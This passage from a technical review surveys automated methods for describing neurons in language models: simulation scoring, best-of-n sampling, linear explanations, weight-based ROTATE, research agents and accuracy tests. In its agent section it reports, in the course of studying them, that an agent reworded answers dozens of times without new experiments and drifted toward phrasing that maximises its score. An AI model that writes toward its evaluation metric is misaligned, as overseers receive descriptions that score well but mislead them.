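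Five members of Lee's group also rated descriptions from 1 to 5 without knowing which format had produced them. The neurons all had scores above 0.35 in OpenAI's data. GPT-4's descriptions got ratings of about 4.4 with both the original format and the best new one. But on a larger sample of neurons chosen in the same way, their average simulation score was only about 0.23. The simulator was a weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which probably explains some of the gap. Still, a description can look right to an expert reading the examples and predict activations on new text badly.

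### Sampling many descriptions and keeping the best

In October 2024, Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce described every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their main change was to ask for many descriptions of each pole and use the simulation score to choose one.

Five candidate descriptions for one pole of a neuron in the model's last layer show why this helps. The neuron fires on fragments such as "ab" in "available" or "stability".

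| Candidate description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| Tokens with capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Specific delimited terms, particularly technical ones | 0.04 |
| Terms related to technical information or official documents | 0.01 |

A model that writes only one description could have written any of these. Even an imperfect score is enough to pick the first one.

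The method needs a fast simulator because it tests many candidate descriptions for each pole. Prompting a large model to simulate activations was too slow, so the group trained an 8-billion-parameter copy of Llama to take a description and a passage and output a number from 0 to 10 for each token. They first trained the simulator on randomly chosen descriptions of about 2,000 neurons. They then used it to find the best descriptions for 2,000 other neurons, and trained the final simulator on those.

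With the simulator ready, the pipeline worked as follows:

1. Run the subject model on a million chat conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text. For each pole, collect the excerpts with the strongest activations.
2. For 2,000 neurons, have GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 50 descriptions of each pole. Each time, show it a different selection of 10 to 20 excerpts, with the strongest tokens marked by double curly braces.
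3. Score each description on 20 new top-activating excerpts and five random ones, and keep the best.
4. Fine-tune GPT-4o-mini to write the winning description at the first attempt.
5. Have the fine-tuned model write 25 descriptions for each pole of all 458,752 neurons, and put the best one in the database.

Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on the best descriptions makes later sampling more efficient. Matching the best of 50 descriptions from the fine-tuned model would have taken 150 from the original. Sampling more candidates has quickly diminishing returns, because the average score of the best candidate follows a power law that levels off.

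One worked example in the prompt gave better results than several, and asking the model to reason step by step lowered the scores. The group suspects that extra examples and step-by-step reasoning both make the candidate descriptions more alike, which leaves fewer distinct ones to choose from.

The group later trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to describe neurons, using database entries for 8,000 of them. It scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, but GPT-4o-mini was faster to run at scale and wrote the descriptions in the released database.

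About $16,000 of the $21,000 cost went to GPT-4o-mini, and the rest to the processors that ran the simulator. The total works out to about a tenth of a cent per candidate, with 25 candidates for each of 917,504 poles. At the same price per neuron, describing Kimi K3 would cost about $12 million, not counting the extra cost of running a much larger subject model.

### Is a higher score than a person's a better description?

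An expert described 100 randomly chosen neurons by hand. The automated descriptions of the same neurons scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for the expert's, and were better for 75 of the neurons. The expert was the best of four people who had tried the task. GPT-4 did worse than human writers in 2023, so this looks like a clear reversal.

This result calls for more caution, partly because the expert tried an average of three descriptions per neuron, while the pipeline had 25. The simulator had also learned from descriptions by a similar model, so it may work better with that model's phrasing. Choi and colleagues checked this with a 70-billion-parameter Llama that had no such training. The averages fell to 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the human ones, and the automated description scored higher for 65 neurons. The automated descriptions kept a smaller advantage,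 but both averages fell by more than a third with the same descriptions, so the score of 0.61 depends partly on the simulator.

For a neuron that responds to reinforcement learning, the pipeline wrote "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning" and gave three examples. The expert wrote "Terms related to reinforcement learning" and gave seven, including "efficiency" and "outcome measures". The pipeline's description scored 0.83 and the expert's scored 0.74. That difference is larger than the average gap between the pipeline and the expert, but most readers would get the same idea of the neuron from either description.

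The group acknowledges that a simulator can learn connections between descriptions and activations during training that mean nothing to a person. It suggests training the simulator on people's predictions of activations instead. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) also argue in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that the describer and the simulator should be different models. If both misunderstand a word in the same way, the description will score well even though it would mislead a person.

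For similar reasons, the rise from 0.151 in 2023 to 0.61 doesn't show that descriptions became four times as good. The subject model, the text, the simulator and the mix of test excerpts all changed. Layers within one model are easier to compare. In Llama, the average score falls from the second layer to about the twelfth and then rises again, so the decline in later layers that OpenAI saw in GPT-2 isn't a general rule. In some layers the scores form two clusters, one high and one low. This may be because some neurons have a simple description and others don't, or because some neurons' patterns are easy for this particular describer and others are hard.

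The descriptions also mostly cover the top of each pole's activation range. The group sometimes found that a behavior it wanted to understand depended on lower activations, where the description might not apply. In experiments with an interface built on the database, it also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

### Describing the whole range of activations

Showing the describer some weaker firings can help, but the result depends on how they are chosen. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, when EleutherAI built its own description system for SAE units, descriptions were too narrow when based only on the strongest examples and too broad when based on a uniform sample. Sampling evenly from each part of the activation range worked better.

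Oikarinen and Weng changed the form of the description instead. They first measured how much the inputs that activate a unit most strongly matter in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set the activation of one unit at a time to zero on 50,000 images and added up the changes in the network's accuracy and loss.

| Images that activate the unit most | Share of the unit's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.3% |
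| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 1,000 | 10% |
| Top 5,000 | 31% |
| Top 25,000 | 77% |

One earlier method described only the 15 images that most activate a unit, which leaves out nearly everything the unit does. A neuron's effect may be more concentrated in language models, since Tigges and colleagues attribute most of its influence to the top and bottom 3% of its range, but those portions still cover far more text than a describer sees.

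A linear explanation is a weighted sum of concepts. For one ResNet-50 unit it begins

2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled + …

where each word stands for the probability that the image contains that thing. If an image has a 90% chance of containing skis and a 10% chance of containing a snowmobile, these terms predict an activation of 2.60 × 0.9 + 2.78 × 0.1, or about 2.6.

To find the weights, Oikarinen and Weng first get a probability for every concept on every image, either from human labels or from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. They then fit the weights to the unit's activations on all the training images, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Finally, they build a short list from the remaining concepts, adding one at a time until the predictions stop improving enough or the list reaches ten. The whole process takes about four seconds per unit.

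The snowmobile unit also fires, though more weakly, on dogs and similar animals. The older methods described only the snow, while the linear explanation includes both.

Activations predicted from linear explanations of ResNet-50 units had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations on 10,000 images the method had not seen, twice the 0.19 of the best earlier method. Human raters also scored these explanations highest in *Beyond Top Activations*, a crowdsourced comparison. But their average on the stricter ablation score was 0.07. Replacing a unit's activations with the predicted ones did 93% as much damage as replacing them with a constant, so even the best method's descriptions miss most of what the network uses the units for.

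A weighted sum is more exact than a sentence, and anyone can calculate its prediction. But it can only include concepts from a prepared list, here a few thousand words. Such a list works better for the contents of a photograph than for a pattern like "stop" after a negation, which depends on word order.

### Reading meanings from the weights

All of these descriptions depend on which inputs researchers collected, and the experiments on BERT showed how much that can change a neuron's apparent meaning. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents ROTATE, a method that avoids part of this problem by looking for a neuron's meanings in its weight vectors, without running the model.

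The matrix that turns w into a score for each token does the same for g and u. If a vector stands for a single concept, a few related tokens should have extreme scores and the rest should be near zero. A vector that mixes several concepts should have a more even spread. A statistic called kurtosis measures the difference:

kurtosis = average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)⁴

Kurtosis uses a fourth power, so a few extreme scores raise it a great deal. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If 10 of 1,000 tokens score 1 and the rest score 0, the kurtosis is about 98.

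Avrahamy and colleagues tested this idea on neurons that earlier researchers had identified as representing a single concept. The typical such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

ROTATE then splits a weight vector, such as a neuron's g, into simpler parts:

1. Rotate g to a nearby direction v whose token scores have a high kurtosis. A penalty for moving away from g keeps v from drifting to a concept that has nothing to do with the neuron.
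2. Save v as one of the neuron's "vocabulary channels", and note which tokens have extreme scores.
3. Ignore those tokens and start again from g, so that the next search has to find something else. Repeat 50 times.

A describer then writes a short description of each channel. The method does use text at this stage, because the describer sees the channel's 50 strongest tokens and passages that match the channel.

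Avrahamy's group tested whether the channels are real parts of the neuron by removing one from g and running the model. The neuron's activation fell to nearly zero on inputs that matched the removed channel and hardly changed on the others. The group also had a model write new sentences to fit each channel's description. These sentences activated the neuron significantly more than unrelated ones for 46% to 71% of channels, depending on the layer. The best result for descriptions based on SAE units was 34% to 49%. The channel descriptions did better, but in two of the four layers tested, more than half of them still failed this fairly easy test.

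To describe a whole neuron, the group combined 25 channels from g with 25 from u, and used the sign of the u channels to write separate descriptions for the two poles. For 150 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was then given a passage that activates the neuron and chose between the ROTATE description and the one in the Transluce database. On passages ranked 100th to 500th by activation, the ROTATE description won 63% to 69% of the time, depending on the layer. It also did well in this range against descriptions based on both the strongest passages and the strongest tokens, but nearly tied with them on the top 100 passages.

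This result would make sense if weights reveal meanings that the strongest examples leave out, but it could also come partly from broader descriptions. A description assembled from as many as 50 channels can mention many things, which makes it more likely to fit any given passage. The judge saw only passages on which the neuron had fired, so the test did not penalize descriptions that also fit passages on which it doesn't fire. The simulation score has the same bias toward broad descriptions. Adding passages on which the neuron doesn't fire would show how much of the advantage comes from accuracy and how much from breadth.

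## What do agents add to a single-pass description?

A single-pass method doesn't test its descriptions. GPT-4, working from a fixed set of examples, described the neuron that fires on "amy" as responding to "adjectives related to texture". Measuring the neuron's activation on a sentence containing "rough" and "gritty" would have exposed the mistake.

A research agent could have run that test. It is a language model that chooses and runs its own experiments in a loop before it reports. It can write text that no corpus contains, ablate the neuron to see how the output changes, drop a description that fails, and condense dozens of experiments into a few sentences that a person has time to read. Each neuron can be studied separately, so thousands of copies of the agent can work at once. Cammarata wants researchers to test explanations of neurons and circuits this way, and Goodfire's *you and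 your research agent* predicts that people will soon be able to apply computation to interpretability with roughly predictable results.

The 2023 work on GPT-2 gives the idea some support, since scores rose when GPT-4 tested and revised its descriptions. But an agent can help only if descriptions are wrong for lack of evidence, because no experiment will find a short description for a neuron that doesn't have one. The agent also has to think of tests that could prove its hypothesis wrong, revise the hypothesis when they do, and include what it learned in the final description. And it has to improve descriptions more than spending the same money in other ways would, such as on a better describer or more candidate descriptions.

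### MAIA

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, an agent that studies image models. According to the MIT CSAIL project page, earlier automated labels are untested guesses that cover few inputs and are often imprecise.

MAIA consists of GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads both text and images, and a set of functions it can call. A user asks a question such as what neuron 42 activates for, and GPT-4V writes code that runs an experiment. Atkinson and Feucht list five functions:

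- `dataset_exemplars` returns the images in a dataset that activate the neuron most.
- `text2image` generates a new image from a written prompt.
- `edit_images` changes an existing image according to an instruction.
- `describe_images` has a separate copy of GPT-4V describe an image.
- `log_experiment` saves a result so that later prompts include it.

The editing function is valuable because it can change one thing at a time. Suppose a neuron's top-activating examples all show dogs on grass. More examples like these would not reveal whether the neuron responds to the dog or the grass. MAIA can replace the grass with sand, and then generate an empty lawn. If the activation stays at 8 on the sand and falls to 1 on the lawn, the neuron responds to the dog. MAIA has no fixed number of rounds and continues until it can answer the question.

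Rott Shaham's group compared MAIA's neuron descriptions with those from MILAN, an earlier single-pass method, and from people who had the same tools as MAIA. GPT-4 used each of the three descriptions to write seven image prompts that should activate the neuron and seven unrelated ones, for a total of 42. Another copy of GPT-4 then read one description at a time and picked the seven prompts most likely to activate the neuron and the seven least likely. If a description is good, the neuron should activate strongly on images made from the seven most likely prompts and weakly on images from the seven least likely.

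This test catches descriptions of the wrong thing, but a description that is too narrow can pass. If a neuron fires on all vehicles and its description mentions only red sports cars, GPT-4 may pick seven prompts for red sports cars, and the neuron will fire on every image. The group also built artificial neurons with known correct descriptions. Human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions of these neurons to MILAN's, and slightly preferred them to human-written ones.

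MAIA was less dependable when other researchers ran it. *Beyond Top Activations* used GPT-4o instead of GPT-4V because it was cheaper and better. MAIA still returned no description for about 10 neurons in one image model and 20 in another, and the researchers had to rerun those. Three open models could not fill the same role because they wrote code that didn't run or lost track of the images when the prompt got long.

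### InterpAgent

InterpAgent applies the same idea to language models. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, mostly tested it on SAE units in Google's Gemma 2 models. One part of the system searches for units related to a topic the user names, and another improves their descriptions in a loop:

1. Start with a description, usually one that a model wrote in a single pass from top-activating examples.
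2. Write 12 prompts that should activate the unit if the description is right, and 12 matched controls that should not. For "Spanish verbs expressing desire", a good control would be a Spanish sentence with a different kind of verb.
3. Run all 24 prompts through the subject model and record the activations.
4. Score the description on seven measures. Some compare activations on the two groups of prompts, and others have a language model judge how well the description fits.
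5. Look at the weakest scores and write a different description. A low score for telling activating passages from others, for example, suggests that the description is too broad.
6. Stop when the best description holds its place and new controls reveal no counterexamples, or after a fixed number of rounds.

The main experiment allowed four rounds, and the system ranked each unit's descriptions by their average rank on the seven measures. A refined description came first for 64% of units with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

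These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because each single-pass description was compared with up to four refined ones. If all five were equally good and their scores varied at random, one of the refined descriptions would score highest 80% of the time. Refined descriptions of the same unit tend to resemble each other, which lowers that figure. If they were identical, the comparison would effectively be between two descriptions, and the refined one would score highest half the time. The chance level is therefore between 50% and 80%, and the results for Gemini and Claude are close to the top of that range.

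The rounds don't show steady progress either. With Gemini, the first round's description won more often than the fourth's. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando take this to mean that one or two rounds are enough to fix most problems, but it would also happen if later rounds only reworded the description. A direct comparison of the final description with the original, on prompts not used in the loop, would be much easier to interpret.

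### One description through four rounds

For example, an SAE unit in the first layer of a Gemma 2 model fires on informal French, but the single-pass description did not mention the language. The agent would treat a neuron in the same way as this SAE unit.

| Round | Description, shortened | Effect size | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | Expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting | 0.00 | 4.07 |
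| 1 | French colloquial expressions in informal discussions of technology | 2.24 | 2.28 |
| 2 | Informal French about technology, troubleshooting and online communication | 2.53 | 1.92 |
| 3 | Informal French colloquial phrases about technology and troubleshooting | −0.72 | 3.50 |
| 4 | Informal French syntax and expressions about technology | 1.39 | 3.21 |

The effect size is the difference between the average activations on the two groups of prompts, divided by the typical spread within a group. Anything above 0.8 counts as large. According to the original description, sentences about understanding technology should activate the unit, but they activated it no more than the controls did. A single-pass describer never receives such a result. The next description mentioned French, and the effect size rose to 2.24.

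But the third round's description is almost the same as the first round's, and its effect size is negative, meaning the controls activated the unit more than the prompts that were supposed to activate it. A few changed words can't explain this, so the difference probably comes from the test prompts. Perhaps some of the controls in that round were also in French. With only 24 prompts, a description's score depends a lot on which prompts the agent happens to write, so when an agent keeps the best of five scores, that score is partly due to luck.

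All four revisions also kept the topic of technology from the original guess. Testing informal French about cooking would be a simple way to check whether the topic matters.

Another problem with averaging ranks is that it discards the size of the differences. For a different unit, "coding snippets and equations" had an effect size of 13.07 and "terms related to medical research" had 0.99. Their average ranks were close, at 2.3 and 2.6, and the agent reported the unit as polysemantic. That may be correct, but the effect sizes differ far more than the ranks suggest. *NeuronScope* (2026) handles units with several meanings differently. It splits a neuron's activations into groups, and its agents then look for the description that best predicts new activations within each group.

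### Agents on real neurons

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also ran InterpAgent on the neurons of a weight-sparse transformer, a model whose training forces most of its weights to zero. It has 12 layers of 4,096 neurons each and was trained on Python code. They wrote 100 prompts for each of 16 kinds of Python syntax, such as import statements and comments, and InterpAgent looked for neurons that were more active on one kind than on the rest.

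The researchers who built the model had spent about a day tracing how it closes quotation marks, and had found four important neurons in the first layer. InterpAgent found two of them in under two minutes. It missed one of the other two because that neuron fires on both single and double quotes, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The agent had an easier problem, though, because it was given separate categories for single and double quotes, while the researchers had to discover that the distinction mattered.

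The agent then described the top neuron for each of 14 categories and predicted which new prompts would activate it. Its predictions were right 75% of the time on average, and more than 50% of the time for 12 of the 14 neurons. It got every prompt right for a neuron that detects Python's error-handling blocks, but only 69% for one that detects class definitions. The 75% average is not high, because these were the most selective neurons the system could find in a model designed to have clean ones.

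Tigges and colleagues used research agents on a much harder target, the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general-purpose model not designed to be easy to interpret. They combined the agents with the attribution tools that trace a neuron's subcircuits. Tracing these subcircuits gives evidence about the neuron's role that a list of passages can't provide.

The agents' experiments produced short, plain-language descriptions. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, and a model could write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. These are good results, but they don't measure how much the experiments contributed. A single-pass description of the same neuron might have done nearly as well. Giving both descriptions to the same judge would test this.

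### Does choosing the experiments help?

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues made a comparison of this kind, though not on neurons. They had an agent work out the role of each component in six circuits that human researchers had already analyzed. The components were mostly attention heads, the separate units in a layer's attention part. In the best-known circuit, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary".

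The agent was Claude Opus 4.1 with four tools. One shows which tokens a head attends to, and another lists the positions of tokens in a prompt. The third, the logit lens, converts a vector from the middle of the network into token scores, as if the model ended there. The fourth, activation patching, replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt and measures how the model's answer changes. In each round, the agent read the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses, and chose its next experiments. It averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component.

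In the one-shot system used for comparison, the same model received a fixed set of results from the same tools and wrote a description in a single response. The results came from ten prompts, with ten randomly chosen alternatives for the patching. GPT-5 then matched each description from either system to one of the published descriptions for that circuit.

The agent did about as well as the one-shot system, and neither consistently matched the human researchers. Unlike most single-pass describers, the one-shot system had experimental results, including some from interventions. So the comparison suggests that letting an agent choose the experiments adds little over using a sensible fixed set, but not that the experiments themselves are useless.

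The scoring may also have hidden an improvement. Each circuit had only two to seven published descriptions to match, and once a description was close enough to the right one, making it more precise earned nothing. Haklay and colleagues identify other problems with using published work as the answer key:

- Published descriptions can be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had described one head as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary passages the previous token got the most attention only 42% of the time.
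- A comparison of final answers ignores how a system reached them. The agent tested whether its hypotheses held on new kinds of sentence, and the one-shot system couldn't.
- The model may already know the answer. When asked, Claude listed the heads in the Mary-and-John circuit and their functions without running anything, and it could guess the main steps of another circuit. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered the Mary-and-John circuit.

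The group tested how much memory mattered by mixing each tool's output for that circuit with a scrambled copy of itself. Both systems kept most of their accuracy until the scrambled copy made up more than 70% of the mixture, and then did much worse. They were therefore using the experiments, though memory may have helped them through the milder noise. Memory is less of a danger with neurons because most have no published description, but this also means there are few correct answers to check against.

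### A test without an answer key

The group's remedy is to compare heads by their effect on the model's predictions. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change those predictions. The researchers exchanged the weights that determine which tokens a head attends to, and separately the weights that determine what it outputs. They measured how much each exchange changed the next-token probabilities and used the average of the two changes as the distance between the heads.

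A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this for each head:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other heads in its group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the score is 0.5. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own.

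| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | One-shot, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping on every circuit, and the published groups did at least as well as either system. The agent averaged higher on two circuits and the one-shot system on three, but most of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. So the agent has no clear advantage on this test either, even though the test doesn't depend on published answers.

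The test only covers how a system groups components, not whether its wording is accurate. Haklay and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. A similar test might work for neurons. If an agent has described two neurons as adding the same thing to the residual stream, swapping their output vectors should do little damage.

### Where the extra work goes

In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared an agent with a single-pass system, EleutherAI's Delphi library, at describing individual SAE units in Gemma-2-2B. They judged that 19 of Delphi's first 50 descriptions failed, mostly because the descriptions were too broad or too narrow, or because they described the unit's inputs when its effect on the output was what mattered.

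The agent had tools aimed at each kind of failure. It could sample weaker activations, see which tokens a unit makes more likely, write its own test sentences, and steer the model by turning a unit up or down while the model generated text. Sometimes this worked as intended. The agent guessed that one unit detected the word "video", wrote sentences about music videos, and found that they didn't activate the unit. It then concluded that the unit responds to recorded evidence.

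Over 27 units, though, the agent's descriptions averaged 81.6% and Delphi's averaged 83.8%, with both using Claude Haiku 4.5. Each scored higher than the other on 13 units.

The agent had trouble with several of the steps that the case for agents depends on. It sometimes found the right description partway through a run and then made it worse by revising it. On one unit it made 45 attempts at rewording its answer, without running another experiment, and gained 2 percentage points. It lost track of early findings in long runs, although its final descriptions improved when it could save notes and reread them before finishing. It rarely used steering, because describing a unit's effect on the output didn't raise its score. About 15% of the units needed that kind of description, which a single-pass describer that sees only passages is unlikely to write.

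Stricter procedures might prevent some of this. Before HYVE, the agent in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), tests a hypothesis about a circuit component, it has to write a plan that states its prediction and what result would refute it. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HYVE has to propose another, taking the failed one into account. An agent under this rule can't respond to a failed test by rewording its hypothesis, though it could still choose tests that are too easy.

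The scoring may also be at fault. Parkhamchuk and Payne had interpretability experts describe the same units with similar tools, and the experts averaged only 67.6%. One expert wrote that a unit fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". That description scored 59% when a model used it to pick out activating sentences, while Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. The expert's description covers more of what the unit does, but the model did worse with the extra detail. If careful descriptions score lower, an agent working toward a higher score will learn to write like Delphi, and Parkhamchuk and Payne saw theirs do this as they revised its instructions. They consider this only weak evidence that the scores have a ceiling. A simple script beat both the agent and Delphi by trying several ways of writing a description and keeping the highest-scoring one.

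### The cost for a whole model

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared InterpAgent with single-pass descriptions on 26 units, using GPT-4o mini. A single-pass description took one model call and seven seconds, and cost $0.0002. The agent took 13 calls and almost three minutes, and cost $0.0061. They put the overhead at 34 times and projected a cost of $0.124 per unit with GPT-5.4, a much stronger model. This projected cost may be too low, since the same projection gives $0.002 for GPT-4o mini, a third of what they measured. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per unit.

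If each pole of a neuron cost as much as one of these units, describing every pole in a model would cost roughly this much:

| Method | Cost per pole | Llama-3.1-8B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call to GPT-4o mini | $0.0002 | $180 | $100,000 |
| InterpAgent with GPT-4o mini | $0.0061 | $5,600 | $3.1 million |
| 25 candidates, scored by a simulator | $0.023 | $21,000 | $12 million |
| InterpAgent with GPT-5.4, projected | $0.124 | $114,000 | $63 million |
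| Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent | $0.39 to $1.70 | $360,000 to $1.6 million | $200 million to $860 million |

Time is a smaller obstacle than money. At three minutes per pole, one copy of InterpAgent would take about five years to cover Llama-3.1-8B, but 1,000 copies running in parallel would finish in two days.

The third row is the method Choi and colleagues used for their catalog of Llama neurons. It runs no experiments, yet it costs almost four times as much as InterpAgent with the same small model. So an agent isn't always more expensive, and a fair test would give each method the same budget. EleutherAI estimates that describing 1.5 million SAE units in a single pass with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost $8,500, or $0.0057 each. The price of 13 calls to a weak model would cover one call to a much stronger model.

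In the comparisons by Haklay's group and by Parkhamchuk and Payne, the agent roughly tied with a single-pass system, which doesn't justify paying dozens or hundreds of times more for every neuron. These comparisons used Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are well behind the current models, and newer agents may choose better experiments and keep better track of them. The InterpAgent results do vary with the model, though a stronger model also improves the single-pass description.

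### Cheap descriptions for all, agents for a few

A fixed experiment can be run on every neuron without an agent to choose the experiment. The *Neuron Persona Library* raised and then lowered the activation of each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B while asking the model "Who are you?" In about 4% of the 884,736 replies, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. When one neuron in layer 7 was raised, for example, it said it was a smallpox virus. One question reveals very little about most neurons, but a small set of such experiments could give a single-pass describer evidence about what each neuron does to the model's output as well as what activates it. The describer would then resemble the one-shot system that performed about as well as the agent in the circuit study.

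Agents make more sense once the set of concepts or neurons to describe has been narrowed down. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) build image and text classifiers that rely on a few dozen concepts selected from a large SAE. They consider agents too expensive for naming every concept in the SAE but affordable for the selected ones, and they still want a person to check the names. A neuron circuit can also be small enough to study with agents. At Parkhamchuk and Payne's prices, studying all 257 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for the Dallas question would cost between $100 and $440.

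The results then depend on how one picks those few neurons. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent choose neurons for safety tests, and it could draw on the automated descriptions, the top-activating passages and a readout of what each neuron adds to the output. The readout matters because a search that uses only the descriptions repeats their mistakes. It would miss the "John" neuron, for example. Selecting neurons by their estimated effect on an answer, as Arora and colleagues did, avoids this problem because it doesn't use descriptions. But it needs a particular answer to start from, so an auditor looking for unknown behavior can search only the automated descriptions and readouts.

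## How accurate are the descriptions?

A description of a neuron can imply several claims, some true and others false, so each claim needs its own test. For example, a reader could take "days of the week" to mean that the neuron fires whenever a text mentions a day, that it fires on nothing else, that it fires more strongly on some mentions than on others, or that it makes the model more likely to write about days.

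| Claim | Test | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron fires on these inputs | Precision | The share of inputs matching the description that make the neuron fire |
| It fires only on these inputs | Recall | The share of the neuron's firings that match the description |
| It fires this strongly | Simulation | How well activations predicted from the description fit the real ones |
| It has this effect | Intervention | Whether changing the activation changes the output as the description implies |

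Suppose 100 sentences in a test mention a day, and the neuron fires on 64 of them. It also fires on 64 sentences that don't mention one. Its description then has a precision of 64/100, or 0.64, and a recall of 64/128, or 0.5. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.64 × 0.5 / (0.64 + 0.5) = 0.56

Precision and recall are both necessary because a bad description can score well on either one alone. The description "any text" covers every firing, so its recall is perfect, but its precision is close to zero. "Wednesday evenings in March" might have perfect precision but miss nearly every firing.

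### Retesting OpenAI's most confident descriptions

The numbers in this example are also the averages that Huang and colleagues measured for GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They drew 300 descriptions at random from the roughly 1,700 that were supposed to be good because they had a simulation score of at least 0.8.

To measure precision, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit a description and put each into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron fired. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the description. Any activation above zero counted as firing. They also checked the test sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and threw out the wrong and ambiguous ones.

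| Description | Fired as predicted | Didn't fire, but should have | Fired unexpectedly on a sentence about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | "every Wednesday evening" | "Thursday is usually reserved" | Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence |
| Color-related words | "violet and pink" | "shades of magenta" | a woman opening a bakery |
| Reflexive pronouns | "They blamed themselves" | "She prepared herself" | twisting a doorknob |

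Descriptions assigned to random neurons had an average F1 score of 0.00, so the real ones did contain information. But the neurons did not activate on more than a third of the sentences that matched their descriptions, and half of their activations were on text that did not match. The simulation score did not predict F1 among the 300 descriptions (the correlation was −0.1), although a strong correlation was unlikely because all the simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1.

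Counting every activation above zero may make the recall figure look worse. GPT-4 wrote each description from five excerpts with very strong activations, and a weak activation on a sentence about Philadelphia may not affect the model's behavior. Counting weak activations also makes the precision figure look better, because fewer of the matching sentences would count if the neuron had to activate strongly.

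Some errors may also come from ambiguous wording. One description in OpenAI's data is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and it isn't clear whether a neuron that fits it should fire on a question mark. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Readers could disagree about whether a neuron for "pizza and related food items" should fire on "mozzarella", so the description's precision depends on who reads it. Huang and colleagues suggest that it might be better to write descriptions in a programming language, because its meaning is fixed.

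### What happened when they changed the neurons

A neuron can fire on years without the model using it to work out anything about years. To test whether the model uses a neuron, Huang and colleagues replaced its activation on one prompt with its activation on another. In their illustration, they record the neuron's activation on "The year after 2000 is", then insert it while the model runs on "The year after 2023 is". If the model relies on this neuron for the year, its answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

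They ran such tests for a few common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which covered about 80,000 of the descriptions. The tasks included converting miles to kilometers, choosing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. For each task, they ranked the neurons in three ways. They then exchanged the activations of increasing shares of each ranking, from the top 1% to all of the neurons, and counted how often the answer changed as expected.

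- Ranking neurons by how well their descriptions scored for the concept worked about as well as ranking them at random. Only the descriptions about numbers did better than that.
- Ranking neurons by how much more they fired on the relevant tokens than on others worked far better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons under this ranking accounted for 80% of the effect.

So GPT-2 XL did have neurons that influenced these answers, but using the descriptions to choose which neurons to edit worked no better than choosing at random. Huang and colleagues also found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way. Arora and colleagues later found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that could switch an answer from a capital to a state, but they found it by estimating its effect on the output.

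GPT-4 was instructed to say what a neuron responds to, so its descriptions were not meant to cover the neuron's effect. The 2023 version of GPT-4 is also an old describer, and the subject model, GPT-2 XL, is even older, dating from 2019, and has no gated neurons. The results are therefore weak evidence of how accurate current descriptions are, but they do show that a description can have a simulation score above 0.8 and still fail the other three tests.

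### Detection and fuzzing

Writing new sentences for every description is slow, and simulating an activation for every token takes a lot of compute. EleutherAI introduced two less demanding tests for SAE units, and other researchers now also use them on neurons.

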